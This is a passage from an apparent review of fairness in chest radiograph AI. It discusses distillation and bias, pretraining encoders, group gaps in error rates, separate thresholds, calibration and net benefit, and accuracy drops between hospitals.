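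The teacher's own fairness helps explain the improvement. Its equalised odds difference was 4.69 points, compared with 6.11 for a student trained without it, so imitating this teacher more closely should make a student fairer. The teacher was also fairer in an experiment on detecting hateful text, where the difference between posts that did and didn't mention race was 1.1 points for the teacher, 6.4 for a student trained without a teacher and 3.0 for a student distilled at temperature 9.

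Some students became fairer than their teachers, so resemblance doesn't explain everything. In the text experiment, the difference for posts mentioning gender fell to 1.3 points, below the teacher's 1.6. On CelebA, students also beat the teacher on the other measure, demographic parity. This compares how often a model gives a positive answer in each group, whether or not the answer is right. It is a poor guide in medicine because a disease may be more common in one group.

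These results don't support raising the temperature as a general remedy for bias, because Mohammadshahi and Ioannou did not test a teacher that was less fair than the student. Closer imitation of such a teacher, like the one in the FairFace experiment, could make the student less fair.

### Students and spurious correlations

In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) examined whether a student inherits a teacher's resistance to misleading clues. Their tasks included recognising blond hair in CelebA, where gender is a misleading clue, and distinguishing land birds from water birds in composite pictures, where the background is misleading. They also used two text datasets. They tested ordinary training and eight methods meant to reduce reliance on such clues, with networks of five sizes, and repeated each experiment three times.

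For the image tasks, they compared accuracy on ordinary test images with accuracy in the worst-performing group, such as blond men. For the text tasks, they used specially written hard examples instead of the worst group. They call the difference in accuracy between ordinary and hard cases the spurious gap, and it is large when a model relies heavily on the clue.

Distilled students scored on average 5.1 points below their teachers on ordinary test data and 7.3 points below them on the hard cases, so they usually relied more on the misleading clues. These averages imply that the spurious gap widened by 2.2 points, but the study's table gives an average difference of 12.7 points, which is too large to be consistent with the other two figures.

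This comparison can't isolate the effect of distillation, because most of the students were also smaller than their teachers, and a smaller network might do worse on hard cases anyway. A better test compares two students of the same size, one distilled and one not. In that test, the distilled students scored 1.4 points higher than the undistilled ones on ordinary data, the two groups' scores on hard cases differed by only 0.7 points, and the distilled students' spurious gap was 2.2 points wider. On the image tasks, the student without a teacher usually did better in the worst group, by 7.5 points in one pairing of sizes.

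Larger teachers did not reliably help. With ordinary training, replacing a medium-sized teacher with a larger one widened the smallest student's spurious gap from 6.5 to 8.1 points. Students learned a teacher's resistance to the clues best when the two networks were similar in size. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a small student may be unable to represent what a much larger teacher has learned. They also found that distilled students made more confident predictions, which could worsen their results on hard cases.

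Better training data reduced the 2.2-point disadvantage in the spurious gap more than changes to the distillation procedure did. Training both teacher and student on better data, which for the image tasks meant equal numbers from each group, reduced it to 0.5 points. Distilling through a series of gradually smaller networks reduced it to 1.6 points, and starting the student from the teacher's weights reduced it only to 2.0.

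### Why one study found fairer students

Mohammadshahi and Ioannou's student networks often became fairer when trained with a teacher, while Cheng and colleagues' student networks often came to rely more on a misleading clue. A fairer teacher alone can't explain the difference, because Cheng and colleagues' teachers also did better than their students on hard cases.

The two studies tested different kinds of bias. In Mohammadshahi and Ioannou's training set for smile detection, 79% of the smiling faces and 77% of the non-smiling faces were labelled young, so age barely helped to predict smiling. But older faces made up only 22% of the set. The difference between age groups was therefore more likely to come from under-representation than from a shortcut. A larger teacher that had learned to detect smiles well on older faces could pass on that ability through its predictions for those faces.

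A shortcut is harder to correct in this way. Suppose nearly all the blond people in the training images are women. A teacher that relies on hair and one that relies on gender will give similar predictions for nearly all the images. A student that relies on gender can therefore closely match the teacher that relies on hair, and its mistake will show only on the few images where the two clues point to different answers. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that students agreed with their teachers more on ordinary cases than on hard ones, at least when the teacher was large. It would also explain why balanced training data helped most.

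By the same reasoning, a teacher that has learned to recognise pneumothorax from the collapsed lung itself should help a student little if almost every positive image also shows a chest drain. The student needs the teacher's predictions on images that show only the drain or only the disease. This is an extrapolation, because neither study used radiographs or varied the strength of a shortcut within a single task.

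### Using the teacher to estimate the student's errors

*Residual-as-Teacher* (Yamamoto and Wainwright, 2026) studies a student model that has labels only from one setting, the source, but must work in another, the target. For example, a hospital might have labelled images from elsewhere and unlabelled images of its own patients. In the standard approach, a teacher trained on the source data predicts outcomes for the target images, and the student learns to match those predictions.

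If the teacher's predictions are systematically wrong, more target images only help the student copy the error more precisely. More labelled source images reduce the random part of the teacher's error, but not the part caused by its design or training method. For example, the teacher may be too simple to represent the true pattern, or its training may include a strong penalty that pulls its predictions towards zero.

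Yamamoto and Wainwright propose using the teacher to predict the student's errors instead. The procedure repeats these steps:

1. Apply the student to the labelled source images and subtract the true outcomes from its predictions.
2. Retrain the teacher to predict these errors from the images.
3. Use the retrained teacher to estimate the student's errors on the unlabelled target images.
4. Correct the student's target predictions by some fraction of the estimated errors, and fit the student to the corrected values.

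Suppose the true risk is again 0.8, and a penalty makes the teacher underestimate whatever it learns by a quarter. A student that matches the teacher's predictions learns a risk of 0.6 and stays there. With the new method, the teacher first estimates the student's error of −0.2 as −0.15, and subtracting this estimate raises the student's prediction to 0.75. The remaining error is −0.05, and the next two corrections raise the prediction to 0.7875 and then to about 0.797. The teacher still underestimates by a quarter in each round, but the error it is estimating gets smaller.

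The method can't find or correct errors if nothing in the teacher's features distinguishes the images with errors from the rest. The developer also has to be able to retrain the teacher, or at least a small model on top of its frozen features, so a hospital that receives only predictions from a vendor could not use the method.

#### What the proof assumes

Yamamoto and Wainwright prove the advantage for kernel ridge regression, a method that predicts an outcome from an image's similarity to the training examples and uses a penalty to keep the predictions from varying too much. The teacher's penalty stays fixed as the number of labelled source images, *n*, grows, while the developer can adjust the student's penalty freely. They construct cases in which the average squared error behaves as follows:

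- matching the teacher's predictions: always above some positive constant
- estimating the student's errors: at most a constant times *n*^(−2*β*/(2*α* + 1))

*α* and *β* measure how quickly successive patterns in the source and target images become less important. If both are 1, the exponent is −2/3, so a thousand times as many labelled images would make the bound on the squared error a hundred times smaller. In these cases, no method using the same data can achieve a better rate.

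The proof requires the teacher and student to use the same measure of similarity, and the student must be able to learn the true pattern. The same underlying patterns must describe the source and target images, though their importance can differ. The relationship between image and outcome must also be the same in both settings, which it wouldn't be if, for example, the two hospitals defined pneumonia differently. The theorem shows that on some problems matching fails and the alternative succeeds, but it doesn't establish this for deep networks in general.

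Holding the teacher's penalty constant may exaggerate the difference in the comparison. A developer with more labelled data would normally weaken the penalty, which would shrink the teacher's bias. A constant penalty is more realistic when the bias comes from a design the developer can't change.

In a test on photographs, Yamamoto and Wainwright trained small teachers and students on features from a pretrained ResNet-18 to distinguish ten kinds of object. The source images were clean, and the target images were pixelated or distorted to different degrees. With mild corruption, matching the teacher worked slightly better than the new method. With heavier corruption, the new method worked better, and for one type of distortion its advantage was much larger with the more biased teacher. The experiment measured prediction error over all images, so it doesn't show whether the method reduces differences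 between groups.

For medical use, the most doubtful assumption is that label errors average out to zero. If 80% of a group have the disease but doctors have recorded it in only 60%, a student that assigns everyone in the group a risk of 0.6 will appear to make no systematic error. The teacher then makes no correction, and the prediction stays at 0.6.

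## Whether the choice of pretraining images changes group differences

Chest radiograph models tend to have similar group differences whichever images their teachers learned from, but the two most detailed comparisons differ on whether the choice matters. In *How Fair are Medical Imaging Foundation Models?*, Khan, Afzal and colleagues (2023) found that teachers pretrained on radiographs led to more accurate models than teachers pretrained on everyday photographs, but also to larger gaps between groups. Lotfinia and colleagues found that race gaps in false alarms were about the same size with every kind of encoder they tested, including one with random weights.

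### Six teachers after full fine-tuning

Khan and colleagues compared three pairs of networks, each with one network pretrained on everyday photographs and the other on chest radiographs. One pair used MAE, which trains a network to fill in hidden parts of an image. Another used MoCo v3, which trains a network to give altered copies of the same image similar features and different images dissimilar ones. The last pair was BiT, pretrained on labelled photographs, and REMEDIS, whose pretraining combined learning with and without labels.

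The researchers fine-tuned all the weights of each network on 76,205 CheXpert radiographs to predict 14 labels, then tested it on other CheXpert patients. They resampled the test images so that the groups were equally represented and each disease was equally common in every group. The gap is the highest group AUROC minus the lowest.

In all three pairs, the network with the medical teacher had larger gaps by both sex and race. The medical MAE network even had a larger race gap than a network trained from scratch. The table gives some of the results, with AUROC multiplied by 100.

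| Teacher | AUROC | Gap by sex | Gap by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, everyday photographs | 79.3 | 0.92 | 2.77 |
| MAE, ChestX-ray14 | 80.0 | 1.58 | 3.09 |
| MAE, CheXpert | 81.0 | 1.49 | 2.85 |
| MAE, ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert | 81.4 | 1.29 | 2.82 |
| Everyday teachers combined | 80.4 | 0.78 | 2.94 |
| Medical teachers combined | 81.6 | 1.39 | 3.12 |

The trade-off is clear for sex but slight for race. Switching MAE's pretraining images from photographs to the two radiograph collections raised the overall AUROC by two points and the race gap by 0.05 points, so the race group with the lowest AUROC probably also had a higher AUROC with the medical teacher. A hospital that chose its teacher only by the size of the gap could end up with a model that is less accurate for every group.

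Khan and colleagues conclude that more medical pretraining data makes models fairer, because the race gap fell from 3.09 to 2.82 points as they pretrained on ChestX-ray14, then CheXpert, then both. Another of their experiments casts doubt on this, since pretraining on 30% of CheXpert gave a race gap of 2.86 points, against 2.85 with all of it. That 30% is about 67,000 radiographs, far fewer than ChestX-ray14 contains, yet it gave a smaller gap. Pretraining on images from the test hospital may have mattered more than the number of images. Training with four times as many passes through the data also reduced the race gap, from 3.56 to 3.03 points.

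The race gaps also differed in direction. Models whose teachers were pretrained on medical images did better than average on White and Asian patients, while those whose teachers were pretrained on everyday images did better than average on Black patients. Two models can therefore have race gaps of the same size but disadvantage different groups. All six models did worse than average on women. Khan and colleagues suspect that under-representation is part of the reason, but it can't be the whole reason, because all six recognised pleural effusion better in women than in men, and the condition is about as common in both.

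#### Balanced fine-tuning

To separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning, Khan and colleagues repeated the experiment with equal numbers of images from each race group. CheXpert's training set has only 5,596 images of Black patients, so the balanced set had about 16,800 images, less than a quarter of the original. All the pretrained networks now had smaller race gaps than the network trained from scratch, and the medical MAE network benefited most. But in most comparisons, teachers pretrained on everyday images still led to smaller gaps than those pretrained on medical images.

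Khan and colleagues attribute the remaining gaps mainly to pretraining. This is reasonable for the differences between teachers, since all the networks were fine-tuned on the same images. It is less convincing for the gaps themselves, which could also come from labelling errors or from a disease being harder to see in some patients. Because the balanced set was much smaller, a comparison with the first experiment can't show how much the balancing itself reduced the gaps.

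The study has two further weaknesses. Khan and colleagues report no confidence intervals or significance tests, although many of the differences between teachers are a few tenths of a point. They also fine-tuned the medical MAE and MoCo networks for half as long as the everyday ones, because the medical networks converged faster. Fine-tuning reduced the gaps in their experiments. With MoCo, the race gap fell from 3.66 points with only a linear classifier trained on frozen features to 3.00 with full fine-tuning. Shorter fine-tuning might therefore account for some of the medical teachers' disadvantage.

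### Equal ranking with unequal errors

Khan and colleagues measured only AUROC, so their results don't show whether error rates differ between groups at a shared threshold. Error rates can differ even when AUROC is equal, as with groups A and B in the first section, and a small shift in scores is enough to cause this.

Take two invented groups, E and F. In each group, the scores of patients without the finding follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The scores of patients with the finding have the same spread but are 1.5 higher on average. If Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*, the AUROC in each group is

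Φ(1.5/√2) = 0.856

Now suppose that everyone in group F scores 0.3 higher than a comparable patient in group E. The order of patients within group F stays the same, so its AUROC is still 0.856. But if the hospital sets the shared threshold 0.84 above the average score of group E's patients without the finding, the error rates differ:

- Group E: a false positive rate of 1 − Φ(0.84) = 20.0% and a sensitivity of Φ(0.66) = 74.5%
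- Group F: a false positive rate of 1 − Φ(0.54) = 29.5% and a sensitivity of Φ(0.96) = 83.1%

Raising group F's threshold by 0.3 would remove both differences. If the false positive rate starts at 20%, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations adds 6 false alarms per 100 patients without the finding, and a shift of 0.37 adds 12. These are the median race gaps that Lotfinia and colleagues found at Stanford and in Boston.

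### Tests within two hospitals

Lotfinia and colleagues built 117 chest radiograph models, one for each combination of nine public encoders and 13 findings. Three encoders were pretrained on medical images and six on general ones. Each model was a logistic regression on frozen features. It was trained on images pooled from several hospitals and used one threshold for all patients.

They resampled the test patients to estimate how large each gap would be by chance. Let *m*ⱼ be the AUROC or error rate of group *j* on the full test set, and *m*ⱼ* its value when they redraw the test patients at random. The chance gap is

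max(*m*ⱼ* − *m*ⱼ) − min(*m*ⱼ* − *m*ⱼ)

where the maximum and minimum are taken over the groups. Subtracting *m*ⱼ removes any real difference and leaves only the sampling variation. They called the observed gap significant if few resamples gave a chance gap as large, after correcting for the number of models tested.

| Race gap within one hospital | Median | Expected by chance | Models with a significant gap |
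|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, Boston | 0.060 | 0.046 | 0 of 117 |
| AUROC, Stanford | 0.034 | 0.033 | 0 of 117 |
| False positive rate, Boston | 0.118 | 0.038 | 107 of 117 |
| False positive rate, Stanford | 0.059 | 0.029 | 54 of 117 |

When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled patients from both hospitals, 40 of the 117 AUROC gaps became significant. They attributed this to the different mix of race groups at the two hospitals.

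Within a hospital, groups can still differ in age and in how staff take their X-rays. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared only patients of similar age at the same hospital with the same X-ray view, the false positive rate still differed significantly between race groups in 88 models, so age and view don't fully explain the gap.

In Boston, the race group with the lowest false positive rate also had the lowest sensitivity in 60 of the 117 models, about twice as many as expected by chance. Among Boston patients under 40, the median false positive rate was 13% for Hispanic or Latino patients and 28% for White patients, but the models detected only 50% of findings in Hispanic or Latino patients, compared with 70% in White patients. This pattern would arise if the models gave generally lower scores to the group with fewer false positives.

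The results for sex were similar. The false positive rate differed significantly between women and men in 93 models in Boston and 55 at Stanford. AUROC differed significantly only in Spain's PadChest, in 8 of 54 models. Seven of those eight detected an enlarged heart, and they performed better in women.

AUROC differed significantly between age groups in 64 of the 117 models, so adjusting thresholds could not have closed the whole gap between them. AUROC also differed by type of insurance in 59 models, but not when Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients of similar age. Patients aged 60 or over account for 81% of the Medicare images and 28% of the Medicaid images, so age probably explains most of the insurance gap.

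#### How much the null results exclude

The test detects gaps in false positive rates much better than gaps in AUROC. In Boston, a typical AUROC gap of 0.060 was not significant, while at Stanford a typical gap of 0.059 in false positive rates was significant in nearly half the models. Any given finding is absent in most patients, so the false positive rate is calculated from many images. AUROC also depends on the images with the finding, which are few overall and very few in some groups.

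Lotfinia and colleagues checked how often their test would detect a gap by shuffling the race labels and adding random noise to the scores of the smallest group. Even before correction for multiple testing, the test gave a *p* value below 0.05 only 25% of the time when the noise created a median AUROC gap of 0.042, and 64% of the time when the gap was 0.078. The test would therefore usually have missed a real race gap of three points, like those in Khan and colleagues' study, in any single model. Finding no significant gap in any of the 117 models doesn't rule one out, because the models share test patients and are not independent.

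The conclusion about false alarms is much firmer, and it agrees with earlier work on networks whose weights had all been trained on radiographs. For pleural effusion in CheXpert, Glocker and colleagues found that the race groups differed by 0.02 in AUROC, 0.07 in sensitivity and 0.05 in false positive rate. Lotfinia and colleagues reanalysed nine published studies on six kinds of medical image and found that at most 1 of 34 gaps in AUROC was significant, compared with 36 of 49 gaps in sensitivity or false positive rate.

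### Changing what the encoder learns

Public encoders differ in many ways at once, so Lotfinia and colleagues also pretrained 22 of their own. All started from DINOv3, a family of general-purpose encoders, and continued training on radiographs from Boston. Some were trained without labels, some with disease labels, and some by matching radiographs with their written reports. Together with the random encoder, they gave another 299 models.

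The researchers trained six of the 22 encoders on a race-balanced set, with 5,576 radiographs from each of five categories (Asian, Black, Hispanic or Latino, White and other). For four more, they edited the reports, either deleting mentions of race, sex and age or adding a sentence that stated them. The table gives the race gap averaged over the two hospitals, in false alarms per 100 radiographs without the finding.

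| Encoder | Models with a significant gap | Median gap |
|---|---|---|
| Public encoders | 114 of 117 | 9.2 |
| Original mix of patients | 146 of 156 | 8.9 |
| Race-balanced | 75 of 78 | 9.6 |
| Reports without demographic words | 25 of 26 | 9.2 |
| Reports stating race, sex and age | 26 of 26 | 10.2 |
| Random weights | 13 of 13 | 9.3 |

Race-balanced pretraining had no consistent effect. Lotfinia and colleagues paired each race-balanced model with one trained the same way on the original mix. The race gap in false positive rates changed significantly in 15 of the 78 pairs, growing in 7 and shrinking in 8. Editing the reports made no significant difference in any of 52 pairs.

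The random encoder had learned nothing about patients of any race, yet its models had the same gap as the others. Such a gap can come from the images and labels used to train the classifier or from differences in how ill the groups are. Teachers may still contribute to the gap, since equal gaps can have different causes.

Balancing may also need a fairer test. The balanced set had 27,880 images, while the original had 180,300, so any benefit of balance may have offset the harm from having less data. The starting weights came from unbalanced general images, and the classifiers on top learned from an unbalanced mix of patients. Using a small balanced set in the middle of the process didn't remove the gap, but the effect of using a large balanced set throughout remains untested.

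The pretraining method had clearer effects. Encoders trained on reports had a higher overall AUROC than those trained in the other two ways, by medians of 0.043 and 0.048. Their AUROC for the worst-performing race group was also significantly higher in 36 of 52 pairs for the first comparison and 40 of 52 for the second. The race gap in false positive rates differed significantly between report-trained and other encoders in 54 pairs, and the report-trained encoder had the smaller gap in 51 of them. Chance variation between training runs is too small to explain this. Changing the method typically changed the gap by 4 false alarms per 100, whereas repeating the same training three times gave results that typically differed by 1.3.

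Those comparisons pooled all the hospitals, so part of the improvement may come from smaller differences between hospitals. Even so, they are a reason not to read the study as evidence that the choice of encoder never matters. The race gap persisted with every type of encoder, but its size varied, as did the models' accuracy for the worst-off group.

### Why the two studies disagree

Khan and colleagues found race gaps of about 3 points, close to the median of 3.4 points that Lotfinia and colleagues found at the same hospital. Lotfinia and colleagues estimate that chance alone would produce a gap of 3.3 points for a single finding, so much of the gap that Khan and colleagues measured may be sampling variation. Chance should contribute less if Khan and colleagues averaged each group's AUROC over the 14 labels before subtracting, but they don't state whether they did.

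Khan and colleagues tested all their models on the same patients, so the differences between their teachers are more reliable than the gaps themselves. If the Black patients in the test happened to have unusually difficult images, this would affect every model. Lotfinia and colleagues also compared models on the same patients, and found no significant change in the race gap in AUROC in any of 364 pairs. But those pairs compared training methods, race balance or edited reports. None compared a medical encoder with one trained only on everyday images, so the study doesn't directly refute Khan and colleagues' main finding.

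Freezing the encoder is unlikely to explain the disagreement. A frozen encoder should pass on more of its bias than a fine-tuned one, yet the study with frozen encoders found less influence from pretraining. The choice of hospital could explain more of the disagreement. Khan and colleagues tested only on CheXpert, and all three of their main medical teachers were pretrained on data that included CheXpert images. Their result might not hold at a hospital whose images no teacher was pretrained on.

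Researchers can also mistake chance gaps for real ones if they treat images as independent instead of resampling patients. A sick patient may have dozens of similar radiographs, so misjudging that one patient can look like dozens of independent errors. When Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled race among patients, so that no real difference existed, a test that treated every image as independent gave a *p* value below 0.05 for 52% of the gaps in false positive rates. Resampling whole patients reduced this to about 5%.

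The evidence favours choosing a teacher by each group's performance rather than by the gap between groups. No study has shown that a teacher pretrained on everyday images improves results for the worst-off race group, and in both studies some ways of pretraining on radiographs improved overall accuracy.

### Other comparisons of encoders

Smaller studies also have not found a type of teacher that is reliably fairer. In *Foundation Models Fail to Close Fairness Gaps in Medical AI*, Khosravi, Khosravi and colleagues trained models on MIMIC-CXR to recognise radiographs with no finding, so a false positive was a missed abnormality. The difference in false positive rates between Black and White patients was 7.1 percentage points for a network trained in the ordinary way, 8.5 for RAD-DINO and 6.6 for Google's encoder. The 95% interval for the ordinary network, 5.5 to 8.8, includes both other values.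 The audit in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* had found larger gaps with Google's encoder than with an ordinary network, but it used CheXpert and different measures.

Better labels narrowed the group gaps in all three models. When Khosravi and colleagues replaced the usual software labels with labels that a language model had extracted from the reports, the race gaps fell to between 5.4 and 6.8 points and the age gaps fell by 35 to 46%. These improvements are about as large as the differences between the teachers. If the new labels also replaced the old ones in the test data, some of the improvement may come from more accurate measurement.

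In *Demographic Bias in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Chavoshi, Li and colleagues compared RAD-DINO, Google's encoder and CheXagent on 1.3 million radiographs. CheXagent had the highest AUROC and the smallest average gaps between groups. Google's encoder had the largest average gap in missed abnormalities, and RAD-DINO had the largest in false alarms. The widest gaps were between age groups, at up to about 30 percentage points. In Khosravi and colleagues' study, by contrast, Google's encoder had a smaller gap in missed abnormalities than RAD-DINO. A ranking of encoders on one dataset and set of groups evidently doesn't carry over to another.

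Some models can classify an image without local training by comparing its features with those of a written description such as "chest pneumonia". Any gap between groups then comes from the pretrained model, the descriptions or the test data, because there is no local classifier. Sourget and colleagues tested six such models on MIMIC-CXR. They found gaps between age groups and smaller gaps by sex and race, except for Asian patients, whose results varied widely because so few had each disease.

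Fine-tuning can increase gaps between groups even on balanced data. For *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification*, Sun, Zou and colleagues (2025) selected 1,200 ChestX-ray14 images with nearly equal numbers of younger and older women and men for each of six diseases. After full fine-tuning, the gaps shrank for GLoRIA, a model pretrained on CheXpert, but grew for the other models. The most accurate model, a version of MedCLIP pretrained on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, also had the largest difference between women and men, 12.6 points of F1 score.

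That result conflicts with Khan and colleagues' finding that full fine-tuning reduced the gaps, but the evidence for it is weak. The test set had only about 240 images, including about 20 of women with each disease, so one image could change the sensitivity for women with that disease by 5 percentage points. The results for two models pretrained on overlapping data also changed in opposite directions, which is hard to explain by their pretraining images.

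Singla, Koos and colleagues (2025), in *Multi Anatomy X-Ray Foundation Model*, report a trade-off like Khan and colleagues'. They trained classifiers on frozen features from CheXpert images of women, men or both, then tested each on women and men separately. With DINOv2, an encoder pretrained on everyday images, the sex of the classifier's training patients made no significant difference. The three encoders pretrained on X-rays were more sensitive to it but had higher AUROCs. The test measures how much results depend on the classifier's training patients, not the gap in performance between women and men. The analysis also treated 200 resamples of the same small test set as separate observations, which can make trivial differences look significant.

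The adapter on top of the encoder can also affect group differences. As the adapters tested by Gupta and colleagues became more complex, differences in AUROC generally shrank between X-ray views, but not between race groups.

### Separate thresholds for patient groups

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) sets out a general method for equalising error rates between groups by using separate thresholds. Equalised odds, the stricter of its two standards, requires groups to have the same sensitivity and false positive rate, while equal opportunity requires only the same sensitivity.

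When the model ranks patients more accurately in one group than in another, there may be no pair of thresholds that equalises both rates. The method then chooses between two thresholds at random for some patients. Two patients from the same group with the same score could therefore get different results, which would be hard to defend in a clinic. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) examines this conflict between fairness to groups and fairness to individuals. Equal opportunity avoids this problem because it never needs random thresholds.

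#### Equal error rates or equal risk

Whether a hospital should equalise error rates at all depends on why they differ. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, argue that it should usually aim for calibrated scores instead. A score is calibrated if, for example, 20% of the patients with a score of 0.2 have the disease. The best threshold then depends only on the consequences of the decision:

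*τ* = *h* / (*h* + *b*)

where *h* is the harm of a false alarm and *b* is the benefit of detecting a case. If detecting a case is worth four times the harm of a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. If the benefits and harms are the same in every group, so is the threshold.

Calibrated scores can still lead to very different error rates across groups. In this invented example, each group has 1,000 patients and the predicted risks are correct.

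| Predicted risk | Group G, ill | Group G, healthy | Group H, ill | Group H, healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 200 | 300 | 80 | 120 |
| 10% | 50 | 450 | 80 | 720 |

With a threshold of 20%, the false positive rate is 300/750 = 40% in group G and 120/840 = 14% in group H. Sensitivity is 80% in group G and 50% in group H. The AUROCs are close, at 0.70 and 0.68. In both groups, every patient with a 40% risk gets a positive result and every patient with a 10% risk gets a negative one. The error rates differ because more people in group G are at high risk, though an auditor might wrongly conclude from them that the model is biased.

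The hospital could catch the missed cases in group H by lowering that group's threshold to 10%. To judge whether this is worthwhile, Pfohl and colleagues use net benefit, which subtracts the weighted false alarms from the detected cases:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × *τ*/(1 − *τ*)) / patients

At the shared threshold, the net benefit for group H is (80 − 120 × 0.25)/1,000 = 0.05. With the lower threshold, everyone in the group gets a positive result and the net benefit is (160 − 840 × 0.25)/1,000 = −0.05, so group H would be better off without the model.

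Net benefit doesn't show which group is worse off, because treating nobody scores zero in every group, however common the disease is. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) therefore scales the usual net benefit by how much treatment helps and adds the share of patients without the disease. If treatment recovers half the loss from the disease, group G's score rises from 0.750 to 0.813 and group H's from 0.840 to 0.865. In this case, the model narrows the health gap between the groups, even though group G has far more false alarms.

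Pfohl and colleagues tested their argument on models that predict heart disease and stroke to guide statin use. Training methods designed to equalise performance across groups typically gave no group a greater net benefit than ordinary training followed by a well-chosen threshold.

The argument supports separate thresholds when a model is miscalibrated for one group. Suppose a score of 0.2 means a 20% risk in most patients but only a 12% risk in one group. That group's threshold should then be the score that corresponds to a 20% risk. This aims to treat patients with the same risk alike, though it may not equalize error rates.

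The Boston and Stanford results don't show which situation applies. Lotfinia and colleagues gave extra weight to the rarer class in training, so their scores don't directly estimate risk, and they tested neither calibration nor separate thresholds. Diseases are also more common in some groups than in others, so some of the gap in false alarms might remain even with perfectly calibrated scores.

Calibration also depends on correct labels, as Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge, so thresholds based on calibrated scores would repeat any underdiagnosis in the doctors' reports.

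#### Objections to using race

*Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) points out that Hardt and colleagues' method assumes every patient's group is known, and that its theory ignores the error from small samples. Both are among the problems Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues raised. The sampling error can be large. If a hospital uses only 20 cases to set a group's threshold for 80% sensitivity, the true sensitivity will typically miss the target by about 9 percentage points. With 200 cases, it will miss by about 3.

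The main ethical objection to separate thresholds is that two patients with identical images and scores could get different results because of their recorded race. Separate thresholds could also encourage doctors to treat race as a biological cause of disease.

Ignoring race can also harm patients. *Designing equitable algorithms* describes a diabetes screening model in which leaving out race and ethnicity would deny screening to nearly 14% of Asian patients who could expect to benefit, and would screen about 9% of White patients who could expect to be worse off for it. This is a good argument for using race where it helps to estimate a patient's true risk. It doesn't automatically extend to radiographs, where race may instead stand in for X-ray technique or labelling errors.

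Including race can also narrow a gap without benefiting anyone. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, a model that included race and ethnicity had the smallest range of AUROCs across groups, but the overall AUROC stayed at 0.75 and the AUROC for Black patients, originally the highest, fell from 0.79 to 0.76. Fitting a separate model for each group lowered the AUROC for every group, especially the minority groups.

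The law may also prevent hospitals from using race-specific thresholds. In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids racial discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A race-specific threshold explicitly treats patients differently by race, so it may be unlawful even if the hospital intends it to reduce missed disease. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans a similar remedy in employment tests, where employers may not use different cut-off scores for different races, but that ban doesn't cover medical diagnosis. In the European Union, data protection law allows organisations to process data on racial or ethnic origin only under specific exceptions, so many hospitals lack the records they would need to set such thresholds.

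Setting a separate threshold for each hospital or X-ray view avoids most of these objections because it doesn't require the patient's race. Lotter tried this for each view on MIMIC-CXR. According to figures Lotfinia and colleagues compiled, it reduced the race gap in sensitivity from 7.7 to 4.2 percentage points and the gap in false positive rates from 9.2 to 7.9. For a model trained at Stanford and tested in Boston, the sensitivity gap fell from 7.5 to 5.4 points, but the gap in false positive rates barely changed.

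## Moving a pretrained model to another country or hospital

A model often becomes less accurate when a hospital in another country starts using it. Disease may look different in the new patients, but hospitals also differ in how common each disease is, which machines they use and how they label their images, so the drop in accuracy alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

### Why accuracy can fall abroad

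When a disease is rarer, a positive result is less likely to be correct, even if the model's sensitivity, false positive rate and AUROC stay the same. Suppose a model detects 90% of patients with a disease and raises a false alarm for 10% of those without it. If 20% of patients have the disease, 69% of the positive results are correct, but if only 2% have it, that falls to 16%.

Wrong labels at a new hospital can lower the measured AUROC of an unchanged model. For example, a model might have an AUROC of 0.90 against correct labels. If 30% of the images labelled positive at the new hospital come from healthy patients, and these images look like those of other healthy patients, the measured AUROC drops to 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.78.

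A new machine might produce brighter images that raise every patient's score, which would leave the AUROC unchanged but make the old threshold too low. A machine that blurs fine detail would lower the AUROC.

The new patients may also be at an earlier stage of disease or have other conditions that look similar. Many former miners in southern Africa have silicosis, a dust-induced scarring of the lungs that can be hard to tell from tuberculosis. *The Case for Local AI Development* examines detection software for both diseases in this group and argues that performance drops when the patients, the appearance of disease or the imaging protocols differ from those in the training data.

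To separate these causes, researchers would have to change one at a time. Having the same radiologists reread images from both hospitals using the same definitions would remove differences in labelling. Researchers could then compare patients of similar age, with equally severe disease and the same X-ray view, and resample them so that the disease is equally common in both groups.

Equipment is harder to isolate, because a second X-ray on another machine exposes the patient to more radiation. Researchers can instead include several hospitals in each country, some of which use the same machines as hospitals abroad. If accuracy still differed between countries among hospitals with the same machines, anatomy or medical care would become a more plausible explanation.

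### Tests between public collections

Rafferty and Rajan trained seven network designs on each of four public collections and tested every network on all four. They used six labels ("no finding" and five diseases) and a single X-ray view, so a different mix of views can't explain the results. The table gives the median AUROC of the seven networks.

| Training data | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on ChestX-ray14 | Tested on PadChest |
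|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (Stanford) | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| ChestX-ray14 (National Institutes of Health) | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| PadChest (Alicante, Spain) | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The median AUROC was always highest when networks were tested on images from the same source as their training data, although three of the networks trained on American images scored higher on Spanish ones. The largest drops were between American institutions. Networks trained on images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) did nearly as well on Spanish images as on NIH images, but scored close to chance on images from Stanford. Networks trained on images from Boston also scored close to chance on the Stanford images, even though the same software labelled both collections.

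Such low scores between two American hospitals are suspicious, because CheXzero, a different model trained on the Boston images, detects pleural effusion at Stanford with an AUROC of 0.94. Rafferty and Rajan also trained each network only once, and the AUROC of networks trained on Boston images and tested on Spanish ones ranged from 0.49 to 0.86 depending on their design. Some of the failures may therefore come from how the researchers prepared the images or trained the networks.

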